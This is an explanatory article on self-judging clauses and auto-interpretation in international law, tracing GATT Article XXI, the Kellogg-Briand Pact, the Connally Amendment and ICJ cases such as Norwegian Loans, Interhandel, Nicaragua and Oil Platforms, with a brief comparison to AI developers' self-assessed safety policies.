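# Self-judging clauses and auto-interpretation of obligations in international law

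## What a self-judging clause is and who decides what a treaty requires

A self-judging clause is a provision in a treaty or similar legal instrument under which a party itself, rather than an outsider, primarily decides whether it may depart from an obligation. The best-known example is in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that underlies world trade law, which leaves each member free to take certain action "which it considers necessary" for its security. Governments have put similar words into treaties on investment, criminal evidence and nuclear weapons. Such a clause makes a treaty easier to sign, because a government that fears being bound in a crisis keeps a way out. It also makes that government's promise less valuable to the other parties, since the party with the most to gain from an exception decides whether it applies. Lawyers have long argued about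 how much less valuable the promise becomes. The same question now arises for AI developers, which have recently published safety policies in which the developer itself decides whether its model has become dangerous enough to require the promised safeguards.

### Each state reads its own obligations

Such a clause can seem shocking to someone used to domestic law, where a court can settle a dispute between a landlord and a tenant over their lease even if one of them objects. States usually have no such court. The textbook *International Law* describes a legal order without a legislature, an executive or a system of courts with "comprehensive and compulsory jurisdiction". Jurisdiction is a court's legal power to decide a dispute, and international courts get it from the consent of states. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations, can decide a case between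 two states only if both have in some way accepted its jurisdiction. Until a court has jurisdiction, each government must work out for itself what its treaties require.

The international lawyer Leo Gross called this auto-interpretation in his 1953 essay *States as Organs of International Law and the Problem of Autointerpretation*. According to Duncan Hollis in *Art and Auto-Interpretation of Treaties*, published on Opinio Juris, Gross thought that lawyers worried too much about the rules for reading treaties and too little about who had the authority to apply them. If nobody has that authority, every party may read the treaty for itself, which will probably produce competing readings that nothing in the system can reconcile.

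Gross accepted that states have the right to interpret their obligations for themselves, but denied that one state's interpretation binds the others. Watson (1977), in *Autointerpretation, Competence, and the Continuing Validity of Article 2(7)*, credits Gross's essay with a thorough analysis of the difference between auto-interpretation and "autodecision". A government that interprets a treaty for itself takes a position and acts on it, but other governments have the same right to take the opposite position. Autodecision would make the government's reading final, so the others would have to accept it.

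Parties can resolve the deadlock by agreeing on a common reading, called an authentic interpretation, or by giving a court or an organisation the authority to rule. Berner (2016), in *Authentic Interpretation in Public International Law*, sharply distinguishes authentic interpretation from auto-interpretation. Berner argues that because the parties made the treaty together, their joint declaration of its meaning has the same legal value as the treaty itself and is effectively law-making.

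A dispute over air routes shows how a state can act on its own interpretation of a treaty (auto-interpretation) and have a tribunal judge it later. A 1946 agreement governed flights between France and the United States. In 1978 Pan American Airlines resumed a service from the American west coast to Paris on which passengers changed to a smaller plane in London. France read the agreement as forbidding the change, and on 3 May it refused to let passengers off in Paris. The United States read the agreement as permitting it, and six days later took the first steps towards an order against French flights to the west coast. Both governments acted without first asking a judge, then agreed on arbitration. In the *Air Services Agreement Case* (1978), the Arbitral Tribunal held that the change of plane was lawful. It held that the retaliation was lawful too, because a state may respond to what is "in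 one State's view" a breach with roughly equivalent countermeasures. The tribunal added that this right narrows once a tribunal is in a position to act and can itself order interim protection, and that a state retaliating before then must do all it can to speed up the arbitration.

Hollis doubts that disputes usually end so neatly. The Opinio Juris post gives the counterexample of a dispute over foreign prisoners whom American authorities had not told of their right to contact their consulates. The ICJ ruled on what remedy the treaty required. The US Supreme Court thought the ICJ had misread the treaty and put forward its own reading for prisoners not named in the ICJ's judgment. So even a court with jurisdiction may only add another interpretation, without settling what the treaty requires.

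### Sole judge of self-defence: 1928 and 1946

The boldest claim to autodecision concerned war. In the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, the United States, France, Germany, Japan and many other states renounced war "as an instrument of national policy" and agreed to settle their disputes only by peaceful means. The Pact's two operative articles contain no exception for self-defence, but governments included one in the diplomatic notes they exchanged before signing.

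*Mr. Atherton to Sir Austen Chamberlain* (Atherton, 1928), an American note to the British Foreign Secretary, repeated a speech by the US Secretary of State, Frank Kellogg. Kellogg held that self-defence was implicit in every treaty and that each nation "alone is competent to decide whether circumstances require recourse to war in self-defence". He did not want to define the term, because an unscrupulous government could arrange events to fit a definition. The only check in this scheme was reputation, since a nation with a good case could expect the world to applaud it.

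Contemporaries saw the difficulty at once. According to an Australian Press Association report of that June, the English jurist Sir Frederick Pollock asked whether Kellogg had considered that implied exceptions might be wider than express ones. In *The Kellogg Treaties Sanction War*, a lecture given ten days before the signing, Borchard (1929) objected more harshly that each party could decide for itself when self-defence was involved, and that Britain had added that defending certain unnamed "regions of the world" counted as self-defence. Given these and the exceptions for wars under the League of Nations and various alliances, Borchard found it hard to think of any war of the previous century that the treaty would have ruled out.

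The argument came back at Nuremberg, where the victors of the Second World War tried German leaders for waging aggressive war. Sellars recounts in *The Defence Response to the 'Crimes Against Peace' Charge* that Hermann Jahrreiss, counsel for General Alfred Jodl, argued from Kellogg's own words that every state was "sole judge" of whether it was fighting in self-defence. On that view, Germany's own judgment settled the matter and left the tribunal nothing to try. The British prosecutor, Hartley Shawcross, conceded that a state decides in the first instance whether it must defend itself, since it can hardly wait for a court while under attack, but he denied that it also had the last word on whether it had acted lawfully. The tribunal agreed, holding in 1946 that a claim of self-defence must in the end be "subject to investigation and adjudication if international law is ever to be enforced".

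This is very close to Gross's distinction, since the state may interpret its right of self-defence but may not decide the question. Sellars thinks this is not a fair reading of the Pact, and accuses Shawcross of stretching the treaty beyond what its signatories had meant in order to answer the defence. Defence counsel at the parallel trial of Japanese leaders in Tokyo made much the same complaint about the Nuremberg judgment. They have a point about 1928, since Kellogg did say "alone" and nobody at the time was planning a tribunal. But the Nuremberg judges' answer rests on the idea that a prohibition is not much of a prohibition if each party can lift it for itself, finally and without review, and that idea does not really depend on what the signatories intended. The same argument recurs in nearly every later dispute about self-judging clauses, as does the reply that the states had agreed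 to exactly such a prohibition and no more.

### What makes a clause self-judging

All states interpret their own treaties, so auto-interpretation alone does not distinguish self-judging clauses from other provisions. If a case reaches a court, the state's reading of a self-judging clause keeps some legal weight of its own, whereas its reading of an ordinary provision is treated as one party's argument.

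*If the State Considers* (Schill and Briese 2009), the first attempt at a general account of self-judging clauses, defines them by two features. The clause gives a state discretion to opt out of an obligation for reasons of its own, and whether the conditions for opting out exist depends primarily on the state's own view rather than that of a court or the other party. The word "primarily" is deliberate, as Schill and Briese use "self-judging" as shorthand and warn that such clauses need not be entirely self-judging.

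They also hold that nobody may presume such a discretion. A state that signs a treaty has chosen to cooperate, so it would be odd to assume that it kept an unstated right to stop whenever it saw fit. The parties have to write the discretion into the treaty, usually by making the exception depend on what the state "considers" or "determines", or on its opinion. A 1986 convention between Djibouti and France on help in criminal cases contains one provision with such wording and one without. A government may refuse to help if it "considers" that helping would probably harm its security or other essential interests. It may also refuse if the conduct is not a crime in both countries, which anyone can check against the two criminal codes. The ICJ and several investment tribunals have likewise treated the presence or absence of such words as decisive or nearly so.

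Schill and Briese do allow for implied discretion in narrow cases, where other evidence makes the parties' intention clear. The Pact of 1928 is a difficult case. Its text did not include the reservation, which counts against Kellogg, but he had announced it openly and added in the June note that no government had dissented from it.

They sort the clauses by what the state escapes from:

- **Exceptions and derogations**, much the most common kind, let a state stay in the treaty while setting aside a particular duty. Under the 1958 New York Convention, for instance, national courts must enforce foreign arbitration awards unless they find that doing so would violate their own country's public policy.
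- **Exit clauses** let a state leave the treaty altogether, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does for a party that "decides" that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.
- **Jurisdictional clauses** keep a dispute away from a court. An Anglo-French arbitration treaty of 1903 excluded questions of vital interests, independence and honour, and became the model for more than a hundred others. In 1946 the United States accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction except over domestic matters "as determined by" the United States.
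- **Reservations** limit what a state takes on when it joins a treaty. The United States joined the Genocide Convention on condition that nothing in it required action contrary to the US Constitution "as interpreted by the United States". Italy objected that this left the extent of the American obligation uncertain.

The main difference between the items on this list is whether other states agreed to them, more than what subject they cover. The other parties to a treaty accept its exceptions and exit clauses when they sign it, knowing what they might lose, whereas a state writes a reservation, or a condition on its acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction, by itself. For this reason, Schill and Briese consider the validity of self-judging reservations doubtful and leave both kinds of unilateral instrument out of their main analysis.

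The New York Convention also shows why these clauses should not be judged by their wording alone. Courts have rarely refused to enforce an award under its public-policy exception, and most read "public policy" narrowly, although commentators once called the exception the greatest single threat to international commercial arbitration. Courts had reason to read it narrowly, because their own countries' businesses depend on the enforcement of awards abroad. The same restraint may not appear where a government believes its security is at stake.

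### Good faith, and what a court may still do

A self-judging clause gives a state discretion, but the state must still use it in good faith. The clause is a treaty term, so it is subject to the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies the rules on treaties. Article 26 obliges parties to perform their treaties in good faith. Article 31 requires them to interpret a treaty in good faith, according to the ordinary meaning of its words in their context and in light of its object and purpose. A government that invokes a security exception without believing that its security is involved has broken Article 26, whether or not any court can hear the case.

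The effect of a self-judging clause determines what a court can do when a state invokes it, and three possible effects are often confused. Suppose one state bans imports from another, cites its security, and is taken to a tribunal.

The clause may remove the tribunal's jurisdiction over the dispute, or over the part of it that the clause covers. The tribunal then cannot even ask whether the government was sincere.

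A self-judging clause may instead make the question non-justiciable. The tribunal then has power over the dispute, but legal criteria cannot answer the security question. Governments have sometimes agreed to this expressly. Letters attached to the economic agreement between India and Singapore bar arbitrators from reviewing the merits of a security decision, even when an investor's compensation depends on it. Non-justiciability is harder to argue without such an agreement. In a case about Greece, Advocate-General Jacobs, an adviser to the European Union's highest court, accepted that judges have few criteria for telling when international tension amounts to a threat of war. Jacobs inferred that review must be very limited, but still refused to call the matter non-justiciable.

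Or the clause may lower the standard of review, meaning how closely the tribunal examines someone else's decision. In what is called good-faith review, the tribunal still hears the case and rules on the exception. It asks whether the government honestly thought the ban was necessary and used its discretion for the purpose for which the treaty gave it, but not whether the ban was in fact necessary.

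Schill and Briese argue that a self-judging clause normally lowers the standard of review, and that only clear wording can do more. They would model the review on the way domestic courts check administrative discretion. They see little need for a separate category of justiciability, because in their view no subject is inherently immune from legal review and what varies is how intense the review should be. Their example of sufficiently clear wording is the 2006 trade agreement between the United States and Peru. A footnote provides that if a party invokes the security exception in an arbitration, the tribunal "shall find that the exception applies". Schill and Briese describe this as taking away jurisdiction. It might be more exact to say that the tribunal keeps jurisdiction but has to accept the exception, though the result for a complaining state would be almost the same.

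A court can also lower its standard of review through its own restraint, which Schill and Briese call deference. The European Convention on Human Rights allows governments to suspend some rights in an emergency, to the extent "strictly required". Those words are not self-judging, but in *Ireland v. United Kingdom* (1978) the European Court of Human Rights gave the government wide latitude because it considered national authorities better placed than an international judge to decide whether there is an emergency and what measures it requires. A court can narrow such latitude in a later case, but it would exceed its powers if it overrode discretion that a treaty gives to the state.

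### The wording of GATT Article XXI(b)

Most of the argument about self-judging clauses has centred on GATT Article XXI, which the treaties on services and intellectual property under the World Trade Organization (WTO) also reproduce. Paragraph (b) begins with a chapeau, the lawyers' term for opening words that govern a numbered list. Nothing in the agreement, it provides, shall prevent a party from taking "action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". A colon follows, and then three items:

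1. relating to fissionable materials, or the materials from which they come;
2. relating to the traffic in arms, and to traffic in other goods that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment;
3. "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

Under Schill and Briese's test, the paragraph clearly contains a self-judging element. The extent of that element is uncertain because it depends on how much of the paragraph the words "it considers" govern.

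The words "it considers" can be read in three ways. They may apply only to "necessary", so that the party decides whether its import ban is necessary, while a tribunal decides whether the interest behind the ban is an essential security interest and whether one of the three listed items applies. They may apply to the whole chapeau, so that the party also decides what its essential security interests are. Or they may cover the list as well, so that the party decides even whether there is a war or an emergency, and a tribunal can examine little except, perhaps, the party's good faith.

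The grammar only partly settles which parts of the sentence are left to the party's opinion. "Taken" in the third item must describe the action, since interests are not "taken" in time of war in the relevant sense. That suggests two separate conditions, that the party considers the action necessary and that the action occurs in wartime or an emergency. But "relating to", in the first two items, could describe either the interests or the action. The sentence also has no "and" or "provided that" to separate the party's opinion from the facts, so a government can read everything after "considers" as a single description of what it has to believe.

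The structure of the article suggests a limit on what a party can decide for itself. Paragraph (a), on withholding information, also depends on what a party "considers" contrary to its security interests, but it has no list. If the party's opinion settled everything in paragraph (b) too, it is hard to see why the drafters included three items there. A defender of the widest reading can answer that an honest government must still ask itself whether one of those items applies before it acts.

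Schill and Briese considered a nearly identical clause in the North American Free Trade Agreement. They thought the party certainly had discretion to decide whether a measure was necessary, and potentially to choose the security interest, but not to decide whether the listed circumstances existed. A WTO panel reached the same conclusion about the listed circumstances in 2019, when it ruled that the existence of an emergency was a matter of objective fact.

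## Norwegian Loans and Interhandel: reservations that let a state decide whether the Court may hear a case

A self-judging condition on the ICJ's jurisdiction lets a government wait until another state has sued it and then decide that the Court may not hear the case. This protects the government more than a self-judging exception in a treaty, which gives it a defence once it is in court. Several states attached such conditions to their acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in the decade after 1946. In Norwegian Loans (1957) and Interhandel (1959), the judges disagreed about whether the conditions were valid, and about the more basic question of whether a state has promised anything if it alone decides what it has promised.

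### Accepting the Court's jurisdiction in advance

The Court's Statute, the treaty that governs how the Court works, lets a state accept jurisdiction before any dispute arises. Under Article 36(2), known as the optional clause, a state may declare that it recognises the Court's jurisdiction as compulsory towards any other state "accepting the same obligation". Two states that have made this declaration can sue each other without further agreement. States usually attach reservations to their declarations, for instance to exclude disputes about events before a certain date. If the parties disagree about whether the Court has jurisdiction, the Court decides under Article 36(6).

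The United States made its declaration in August 1946. The draft before the Senate already excluded disputes over matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of the United States, but it left the Court to decide which matters those were. Tom Connally, who chaired the Senate's foreign relations committee, proposed adding "as determined by the United States of America". The Senate agreed by 51 votes to 12, and the addition became known as the Connally Amendment. *Dissenting Opinion of Sir Hersch Lauterpacht* (1959) shows from the Congressional Record that the senators knew the words might be incompatible with the Court's Statute and spent most of the debate on that question.

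Other governments copied the formula. France's 1949 declaration excluded matters essentially within the national jurisdiction "as understood by the Government of the French Republic". Mexico, Pakistan and Liberia used similar wording, and India and South Africa replaced their existing acceptances in order to add it. In April 1957 Britain excluded any question that, in its own government's opinion, affected its national security.

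### Norway borrows France's reservation

The dispute that tested the formula concerned bonds that the Norwegian state and two Norwegian banks had issued on the French market and elsewhere between 1885 and 1909. France maintained that the bonds contained a gold clause, a promise to repay the debt's value in gold, and Norway disputed this. After 1914 Norway's central bank stopped exchanging its notes for gold at various times. According to the International Court of Justice's summary of the case, a Norwegian law of December 1923 then let debtors who had promised gold postpone payment if the creditor refused banknotes at their face value. French bondholders stood to lose a good deal. France also complained of discrimination. Read (1957) recounted in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Read* that one of the banks admitted in 1925 that it had treated Swedish bondholders better, out of good will.

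The two governments exchanged notes for thirty years. France proposed a commission of experts, arbitration or the ICJ, and Norway replied each time that the bondholders should go to the Norwegian courts, which they never did. In July 1955 France sued under the optional clause.

Norway's own declaration had no reservation about domestic matters. Its only condition was reciprocity, the rule that a state sued before the Court may rely on the limits in its opponent's acceptance. Norway argued mainly that the loan contracts were a matter of Norwegian law and so outside the Court's jurisdiction. It added that if any doubt remained, it would rely on France's reservation and declare the dispute to be within Norway's national jurisdiction.

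In the *Case of Certain Norwegian Loans* (1957), the International Court of Justice accepted Norway's fallback argument. The majority reasoned that two unilateral declarations give the Court jurisdiction only as far as they coincide. France's declaration was the narrower of the two, so its limits applied to both states. Norway could therefore exclude disputes "understood by Norway" to be essentially domestic, just as France could have done if Norway had sued. France argued that a 1907 convention on contract debts made such debts an international question, but the Court answered that the convention only required a creditor state to try arbitration before using force. By twelve votes to three, the Court held that it had no jurisdiction, without examining whether the bonds were a domestic matter.

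The Court also did not ask whether the French reservation was valid. The majority observed that neither party had challenged it and that both treated it as expressing their common will, so the Court would apply it "as it stands and as the Parties recognize it", without prejudging its validity. This reasoning is weak because the parties to a case of this kind would never challenge the reservation. France could hardly attack its own declaration, and Norway was winning by relying on it. Guerrero (1957), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Guerrero*, recalled that in a 1929 dispute between France and Switzerland the Court's predecessor had raised a conflict with its Statute on its own initiative, although both parties wanted it to follow their agreement.

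### Lauterpacht's argument that the acceptance was void

Lauterpacht voted with the majority but rejected its reasoning. He thought the Court had no jurisdiction because France had never validly accepted it, so there was no French reservation for Norway to rely on. *Separate Opinion of Judge Sir Hersch Lauterpacht* calls the French formula an "automatic reservation" because once a government invokes it, the Court can only record that it has done so.

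The argument against the French reservation starts from Article 36(6) of the Statute, under which the Court settles disputes about its jurisdiction. The reservation lets France settle them on one ground. A court created by a statute cannot act against it, even if both parties want it to. Lauterpacht compared the reservation to accepting the Court's jurisdiction on condition that it sit in secret or that judges of certain nationalities stand down, conditions that everyone would agree the Court had to refuse.

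Defenders of these reservations argued that a state that need not accept the Court's jurisdiction at all may choose to accept very little of it. Lauterpacht agreed that a government may limit its acceptance to the barest minimum, but held that the Court must still decide whether a given case falls within that minimum. A subtler argument was that the Court does decide, because it interprets the declaration as ending jurisdiction when the defendant calls the matter domestic, and then finds that the defendant has done so. Lauterpacht dismissed this as verbal, since the defendant's decision determined the Court's ruling.

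A state can make its consent depend on a fact it controls, and nobody thinks a declaration invalid because the state can cancel it by giving notice. The problem with a self-judging reservation is that it lets the state withdraw its consent after the other side has filed. The Court had ruled out a similar exit in the *Nottebohm* case in 1953, when it held that a declaration which lapses after a suit has begun does not end the suit. Lauterpacht made the same point about the word "compulsory" in Article 36(2), which means little if the defendant can decide whether to accept jurisdiction after the case has been filed.

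His next argument did not depend on the Statute. He wrote that an instrument that lets a party determine "the existence of its obligation" is a statement of political purpose, not a valid legal instrument. He considered this a general principle of law and cited the French Civil Code, under which an obligation is null if it depends purely on the will of the person who owes it.

Governments regard many treaties as binding even though no court can enforce them. Lauterpacht's answer to this obvious objection closely follows the distinction Gross had drawn a few years earlier between auto-interpretation and autodecision. An ordinary treaty has a content of its own, and neither party has to accept the other's reading of it, whereas the French formula required the other party and the Court to accept France's reading.

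Another reply was that the reservation covered only domestic matters and left a real obligation everywhere else. Lauterpacht answered that "domestic" can be read broadly. Tariffs, immigration and the treatment of foreigners all involve a state acting on its own territory under its own laws, and so do most of the events that lead one state to sue another. Even in a territorial dispute, over Antarctica in 1955, Argentina cited Britain's exclusion of domestic questions as one reason for refusing to litigate. If nearly every dispute can plausibly count as domestic and the defendant alone decides whether it does, legal obligation shrinks, in Lauterpacht's phrase, "to a vanishing point".

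This part of the argument is weaker against narrower clauses, as Lauterpacht later acknowledged. In 1959 he imagined a government that excluded matters arising in hostilities, "as determined by that government", and then invoked the exclusion over an event in undisturbed peacetime. A court might be able to review that decision. The objection is therefore strongest when the self-judging words apply to a category without clear limits, rather than to something as recognisable as a war.

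### Whether good faith could save the obligation

The most promising way to uphold these declarations as valid was to rely on good faith. If a government may call a dispute domestic only when it honestly believes so, it has accepted a real obligation, and a court could identify an abuse. Norway itself accepted in its pleadings that a government would abuse its right by using the reservation in a case that was "manifestly" not domestic, and that the Court could then proceed. *Opinion dissidente de M. Basdevant* relies heavily on this concession. Basdevant read Norway as never having claimed that its word was final, and as having left the Court free to check whether the dispute was really domestic.

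Lauterpacht had once agreed, arguing in a 1953 report to the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and codifies international law, that the duty of good faith kept such declarations legally binding. Four years later he withdrew the argument. He now thought that a duty to act in good faith has legal meaning only if an impartial body can find that a state has broken it, and the states that made these reservations had refused the Court that power. They had offered their reputation and public opinion as the restraint, much as Kellogg had done over self-defence in 1928. He added that, to find that a government had called a dispute domestic in bad faith, the Court would have to show that the government's legal position was so plainly wrong as to be dishonest, which would mean trying much of the case before knowing whether it had jurisdiction.

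The first of these reasons seems too strong. If a duty of good faith had no legal effect without a judge to review it, many treaty obligations would have none either, and Lauterpacht did not want that result. He needed the narrower claim that the wording of these reservations excluded review of good faith along with everything else. That is a question of interpretation, on which the American record supported him more than the French one did. The practical difficulty is real but can be overcome, since the ICJ reviewed the good faith of a discretionary refusal in 2008, in Djibouti's case against France. In that case, however, the discretion came from a treaty provision and did not control the Court's own jurisdiction.

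### Whether the Court could strike out the words

If the self-judging words were invalid, the Court might have ignored them and kept the rest of France's acceptance, including an ordinary exclusion of domestic matters. The judges would then have decided which matters were domestic. Lauterpacht accepted that courts may cut an invalid term out of an instrument, but only if the term is not essential to it, and he thought the self-judging words were essential. The rapporteur of the foreign affairs committee of the French Chamber had assured deputies that the reservation safeguarded French sovereignty "in all spheres and in all circumstances". In Lauterpacht's view, a court whose jurisdiction rests on consent could not hold France to an acceptance it would never have given, so the whole declaration had to be treated as void.

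Severance would also have had the odd result of rewarding France, which had written the invalid words, and depriving Norway of the defence it based on them. Guerrero did not set out a theory of severance, but he agreed that the reservation was void and concluded that the Court could not decline jurisdiction because of it.

France's later conduct counts against the claim that the words were essential to it. In 1959 it made a new declaration without them and stayed in the system, and India did the same. France gave the words up within a decade, after seeing their drawbacks, so they may have been less important than its parliament was told. Lauterpacht could fairly reply that a court has to judge what a state meant when it signed.

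The Court had already heard a case in which both parties had self-judging reservations, a dispute between France and the United States over the rights of American citizens in Morocco, decided in 1952. Lauterpacht pointed out that the United States had not objected to jurisdiction and had expressly denied that its declaration obliged it to appear. In his view, it had simply agreed to let the Court hear that particular case. *Norwegian Loans* was therefore the first case in which a party claimed the right to decide, in the Court's place, whether the Court had jurisdiction.

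### Interhandel: the question comes back

Interhandel was a Swiss holding company that owned most of General Aniline and Film, a chemicals firm in the United States. During the Second World War, the American government seized the shares as enemy property, on the ground that the German company IG Farben really controlled them. Switzerland maintained that Interhandel had cut its ties with IG Farben in 1940, before the United States entered the war. In *Interhandel (Switzerland v. United States of America)*, Switzerland applied to the International Court of Justice in October 1957 for a declaration that the United States had to return the assets or, failing that, submit the dispute to arbitration or conciliation.

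This time the state that had written the reservation was the defendant. The United States declared that it had determined the sale of the shares to be a domestic matter. It made no such determination about the original seizure, arguing only that international law left that matter to the United States. Its lawyers told the Court that this limited use of the reservation was "not arbitrary", but they also assumed that the Court would not examine a state's motives for invoking it. Switzerland argued that the reservation was invalid and that, even if it was valid, the United States had used it arbitrarily. Because Switzerland disputed the reservation's validity, the Court's 1957 reason for not ruling on that question no longer applied.

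In Interhandel, the Court held by ten votes to five that it did not need to rule on the United States' objection under its self-judging reservation. American law did not allow the government to sell the disputed shares while Interhandel's own lawsuit was still running in the American courts, and the US lawyers had conceded that the objection was for the moment "somewhat moot". The Court then found, by nine votes to six, that Switzerland's claim was inadmissible because Interhandel had not yet exhausted its remedies in the United States.

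Four judges addressed the validity of the reservation and thought it incompatible with Article 36(6), but they disagreed about the consequence. Lauterpacht and the Australian judge Sir Percy Spender held that it made the whole American declaration invalid. The Court's president, Helge Klaestad of Norway, and Enrique Armand-Ugon of Uruguay thought that the Court could disregard the offending words and keep the rest. Klaestad reasoned that the United States had meant to give a real acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, and that the Court should give effect to as much of it as the Statute allowed.

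Lauterpacht answered by citing the Senate's record. In 1897 it refused consent to an arbitration treaty with Britain, even though the treaty sent the gravest disputes to a panel of six, half appointed by each side, on which five members had to agree. It amended a series of later arbitration treaties so that each dispute would need a further treaty, and therefore a two-thirds vote of the Senate. In 1919 it wanted the United States to join the League of Nations only if the country kept the exclusive right to decide which questions were domestic. Lauterpacht thought that, after half a century of this, nobody could suppose that the Senate would have accepted the Court's jurisdiction without the Connally Amendment. On the facts, his argument is the stronger one, and the case for severance is weaker for the United States than for France.

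Lauterpacht also used the case to show what good-faith review would involve. The United States' distinction between seizing the shares and selling them was hard to defend, because a government cannot return assets it has sold. A court would have to decide whether the distinction was unreal but not unreasonable, unreasonable but not arbitrary, or arbitrary but not in bad faith. He thought no court could safely base its jurisdiction on such fine differences.

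Lauterpacht's own solution would have favoured the United States, because no state could have relied on its declaration to sue it. He accepted this because the same ruling would have stopped the United States from suing other states. Under the majority's approach, as long as the Court treats these declarations as effective, any state sued by a government that made such a reservation can invoke the reservation against it. Lauterpacht observed that a government may be confident that it will invoke the reservation sparingly, but it cannot be sure that its opponents will do the same. He called this the only legal sanction that such a reservation carries.

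### Bulgaria uses the Connally Amendment

The United States faced that sanction within a year. In July 1955 Bulgarian fighters had shot down an Israeli airliner that strayed over Bulgaria, killing all 58 people on board, several of them Americans. The United States sued Bulgaria in October 1957. Bulgaria invoked the Connally Amendment through reciprocity and determined that the defence of its airspace was a domestic matter.

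The American lawyers first answered with the good-faith argument. They wrote that the reservation did not allow a state to make an arbitrary determination, and that the destruction of a foreign airliner could not be a domestic affair. In May 1960 the United States abandoned this argument, telling the Court it had concluded on further study that a determination under the reservation barred the case even if it was arbitrary. It withdrew the suit, and the Court removed the case from its list on 30 May.

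The amendment may not have cost the United States the case. Israel had sued over the same aircraft and lost in 1959, when the Court held that Bulgaria's 1921 acceptance of jurisdiction, on which the United States also relied, had lapsed. But the retreat matters for the argument about good faith, because the state that had invented the formula now adopted Lauterpacht's reading of it. The government probably preferred losing one case to conceding that judges could review its determinations in every later one.

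### Who dropped these reservations and who kept them

Several governments had already given up their self-judging reservations after seeing that these could be used against them. Britain removed its national-security wording in 1958. France, the first state to lose a case because of its own reservation, replaced it in 1959, two years after the Norwegian Loans judgment. India replaced its reservation the same year, and Pakistan followed in 1960. South Africa ended its acceptance of the Court's compulsory jurisdiction in 1967.

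President Eisenhower's administration supported repealing the Connally Amendment, but the Senate kept it. The amendment remained until the United States gave notice in October 1985 that it was ending its acceptance of compulsory jurisdiction, the year after the Court decided it could hear Nicaragua's case against the United States. The United States had not invoked the amendment in that case, and the Court relied on the 1946 declaration as a valid basis for jurisdiction. That is hard to reconcile with Lauterpacht's view that the declaration had been void from the start, although nobody had asked the Court to rule on the point.

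Liberia, Malawi, Mexico, the Philippines and Sudan still have reservations of this type. Sudan adopted its reservation in 1958, Malawi in 1966 and the Philippines in 1972, all after *Norwegian Loans* had shown how an opponent could use such a reservation against the state that made it. This reciprocity mainly deters governments that expect to bring cases. A state that expects only to be sued loses little by reserving the right to decide whether the Court may hear a case. The Court has never ruled on whether such a reservation is valid.

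## Nicaragua and Oil Platforms: security exceptions without the words "it considers"

When Nicaragua sued the United States in 1984, a commercial treaty between the two countries gave the United States a possible defence. The treaty allowed measures "necessary to protect" a party's "essential security interests" without specifying who decides what is necessary. Iran later sued the United States under a treaty with almost the same clause. In three judgments across the two cases, the ICJ treated necessity as a question it could decide, and it rejected the American defence each time. In the first judgment, it also compared the clause with GATT Article XXI, and lawyers still disagree about what that comparison implies for clauses that contain the words "it considers".

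### The mining, the attacks and the embargo against Nicaragua

The United States gave aid to the Sandinista government that took power in Nicaragua in 1979. It ended the aid in 1981, citing reports that Nicaragua was helping to arm guerrillas in El Salvador, and began to support the contras, who were fighting the government. In 1983 and early 1984 people working for the United States attacked Nicaraguan ports, oil installations and a naval base, and laid mines in Nicaraguan harbours. On 1 May 1985 President Reagan imposed a general trade embargo.

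The two countries' 1956 Treaty of Friendship, Commerce and Navigation promised freedom of commerce and navigation between their territories. Article XXI contained the security exception, which is separate from the customary defence of necessity. Article XXIV gave the Court jurisdiction over any dispute about the treaty's "interpretation or application". After the Court ruled in November 1984 that it could hear the case, the United States took no further part, so the judges never heard a full American argument about what the exception meant.

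The International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986) gives two reasons why the security exception in Article XXI of the 1956 treaty did not remove the Court's jurisdiction. First, the exception was part of the treaty, so a dispute about it was a dispute about the treaty's interpretation or application. Second, the treaty "speaks simply of 'necessary' measures", whereas GATT Article XXI, which already existed in 1956, covers action that a party "considers necessary".

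The Court then set a two-part test, asking whether the risk to the security interests was "reasonable" and whether the measures were necessary and "not merely useful". It accepted that essential security interests extend well beyond defence against an armed attack.

The Court found that the mining and the attacks "cannot possibly be justified" as necessary, though it explained this only briefly. In its separate discussion of self-defence, it observed that the American operations had begun months after El Salvador's government beat back the guerrillas' main offensive in January 1981. The President did not formally find that Nicaragua posed an "unusual and extraordinary threat" until 1 May 1985, so that finding could not justify anything the United States had done before then.

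The embargo was a harder case, because it was an economic measure of the kind the treaty dealt with and the President had made his finding on the same day. The Court rejected the security justification because no evidence showed how Nicaragua's policies had become a threat to essential security interests in May 1985. Those policies had been consistent for four years, and the United States had criticised them throughout. The Court held by fourteen votes to one that the mining breached the treaty, and by twelve to three that the embargo and the attacks did.

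The Court's reasoning on the embargo is open to criticism, because a danger can build up slowly and a government that tries milder measures first should not find it harder to justify a stronger one later. The United States had stopped its aid in 1981 and cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90 per cent in 1983. But it was best placed to explain why it needed a full embargo by 1985, and it had chosen not to appear before the Court. It did defend the embargo at the GATT, where it opposed Nicaragua's request for a panel on the ground that Article XXI left each party to judge what was necessary (GATT, 1986).

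### The American attacks on Iran's oil platforms

The *Oil Platforms* case arose from the Iran-Iraq War, during which both sides laid mines in the Persian Gulf and many neutral ships came under attack. On 16 October 1987 a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag. The United States blamed Iran, and three days later its navy destroyed or badly damaged two platforms in Iran's Reshadat oil complex. On 14 April 1988 the American warship *Samuel B. Roberts* struck a mine near Bahrain, and four days later American forces attacked the Salman and Nasr complexes. Iran sued under the two countries' 1955 Treaty of Amity, which protected freedom of commerce between their territories.

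The United States argued that the treaty's security exception was wider than the right of self-defence, and that a party applying it in good faith should have "a measure of discretion". In its judgment on the platforms, the International Court of Justice (2003) interpreted the exception in light of the general law on the use of force. The Vienna Convention requires an interpreter to take account of other rules that bind the parties, and the treaty began with a declaration of "firm and enduring peace and sincere friendship" between the two countries. The Court concluded that the parties could not have meant the exception to cover an unlawful use of force by one against the other. The United States did not deny using force, so its attacks could count as "necessary" only if they were lawful self-defence.

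That made the test much stricter. The United States had to prove that Iran had carried out an armed attack on it, that its response was necessary and proportionate, and that the platforms were legitimate military targets. The Court found that necessity in the law of self-defence is "strict and objective" and allows no discretion, so it did not decide whether the treaty exception allowed any.

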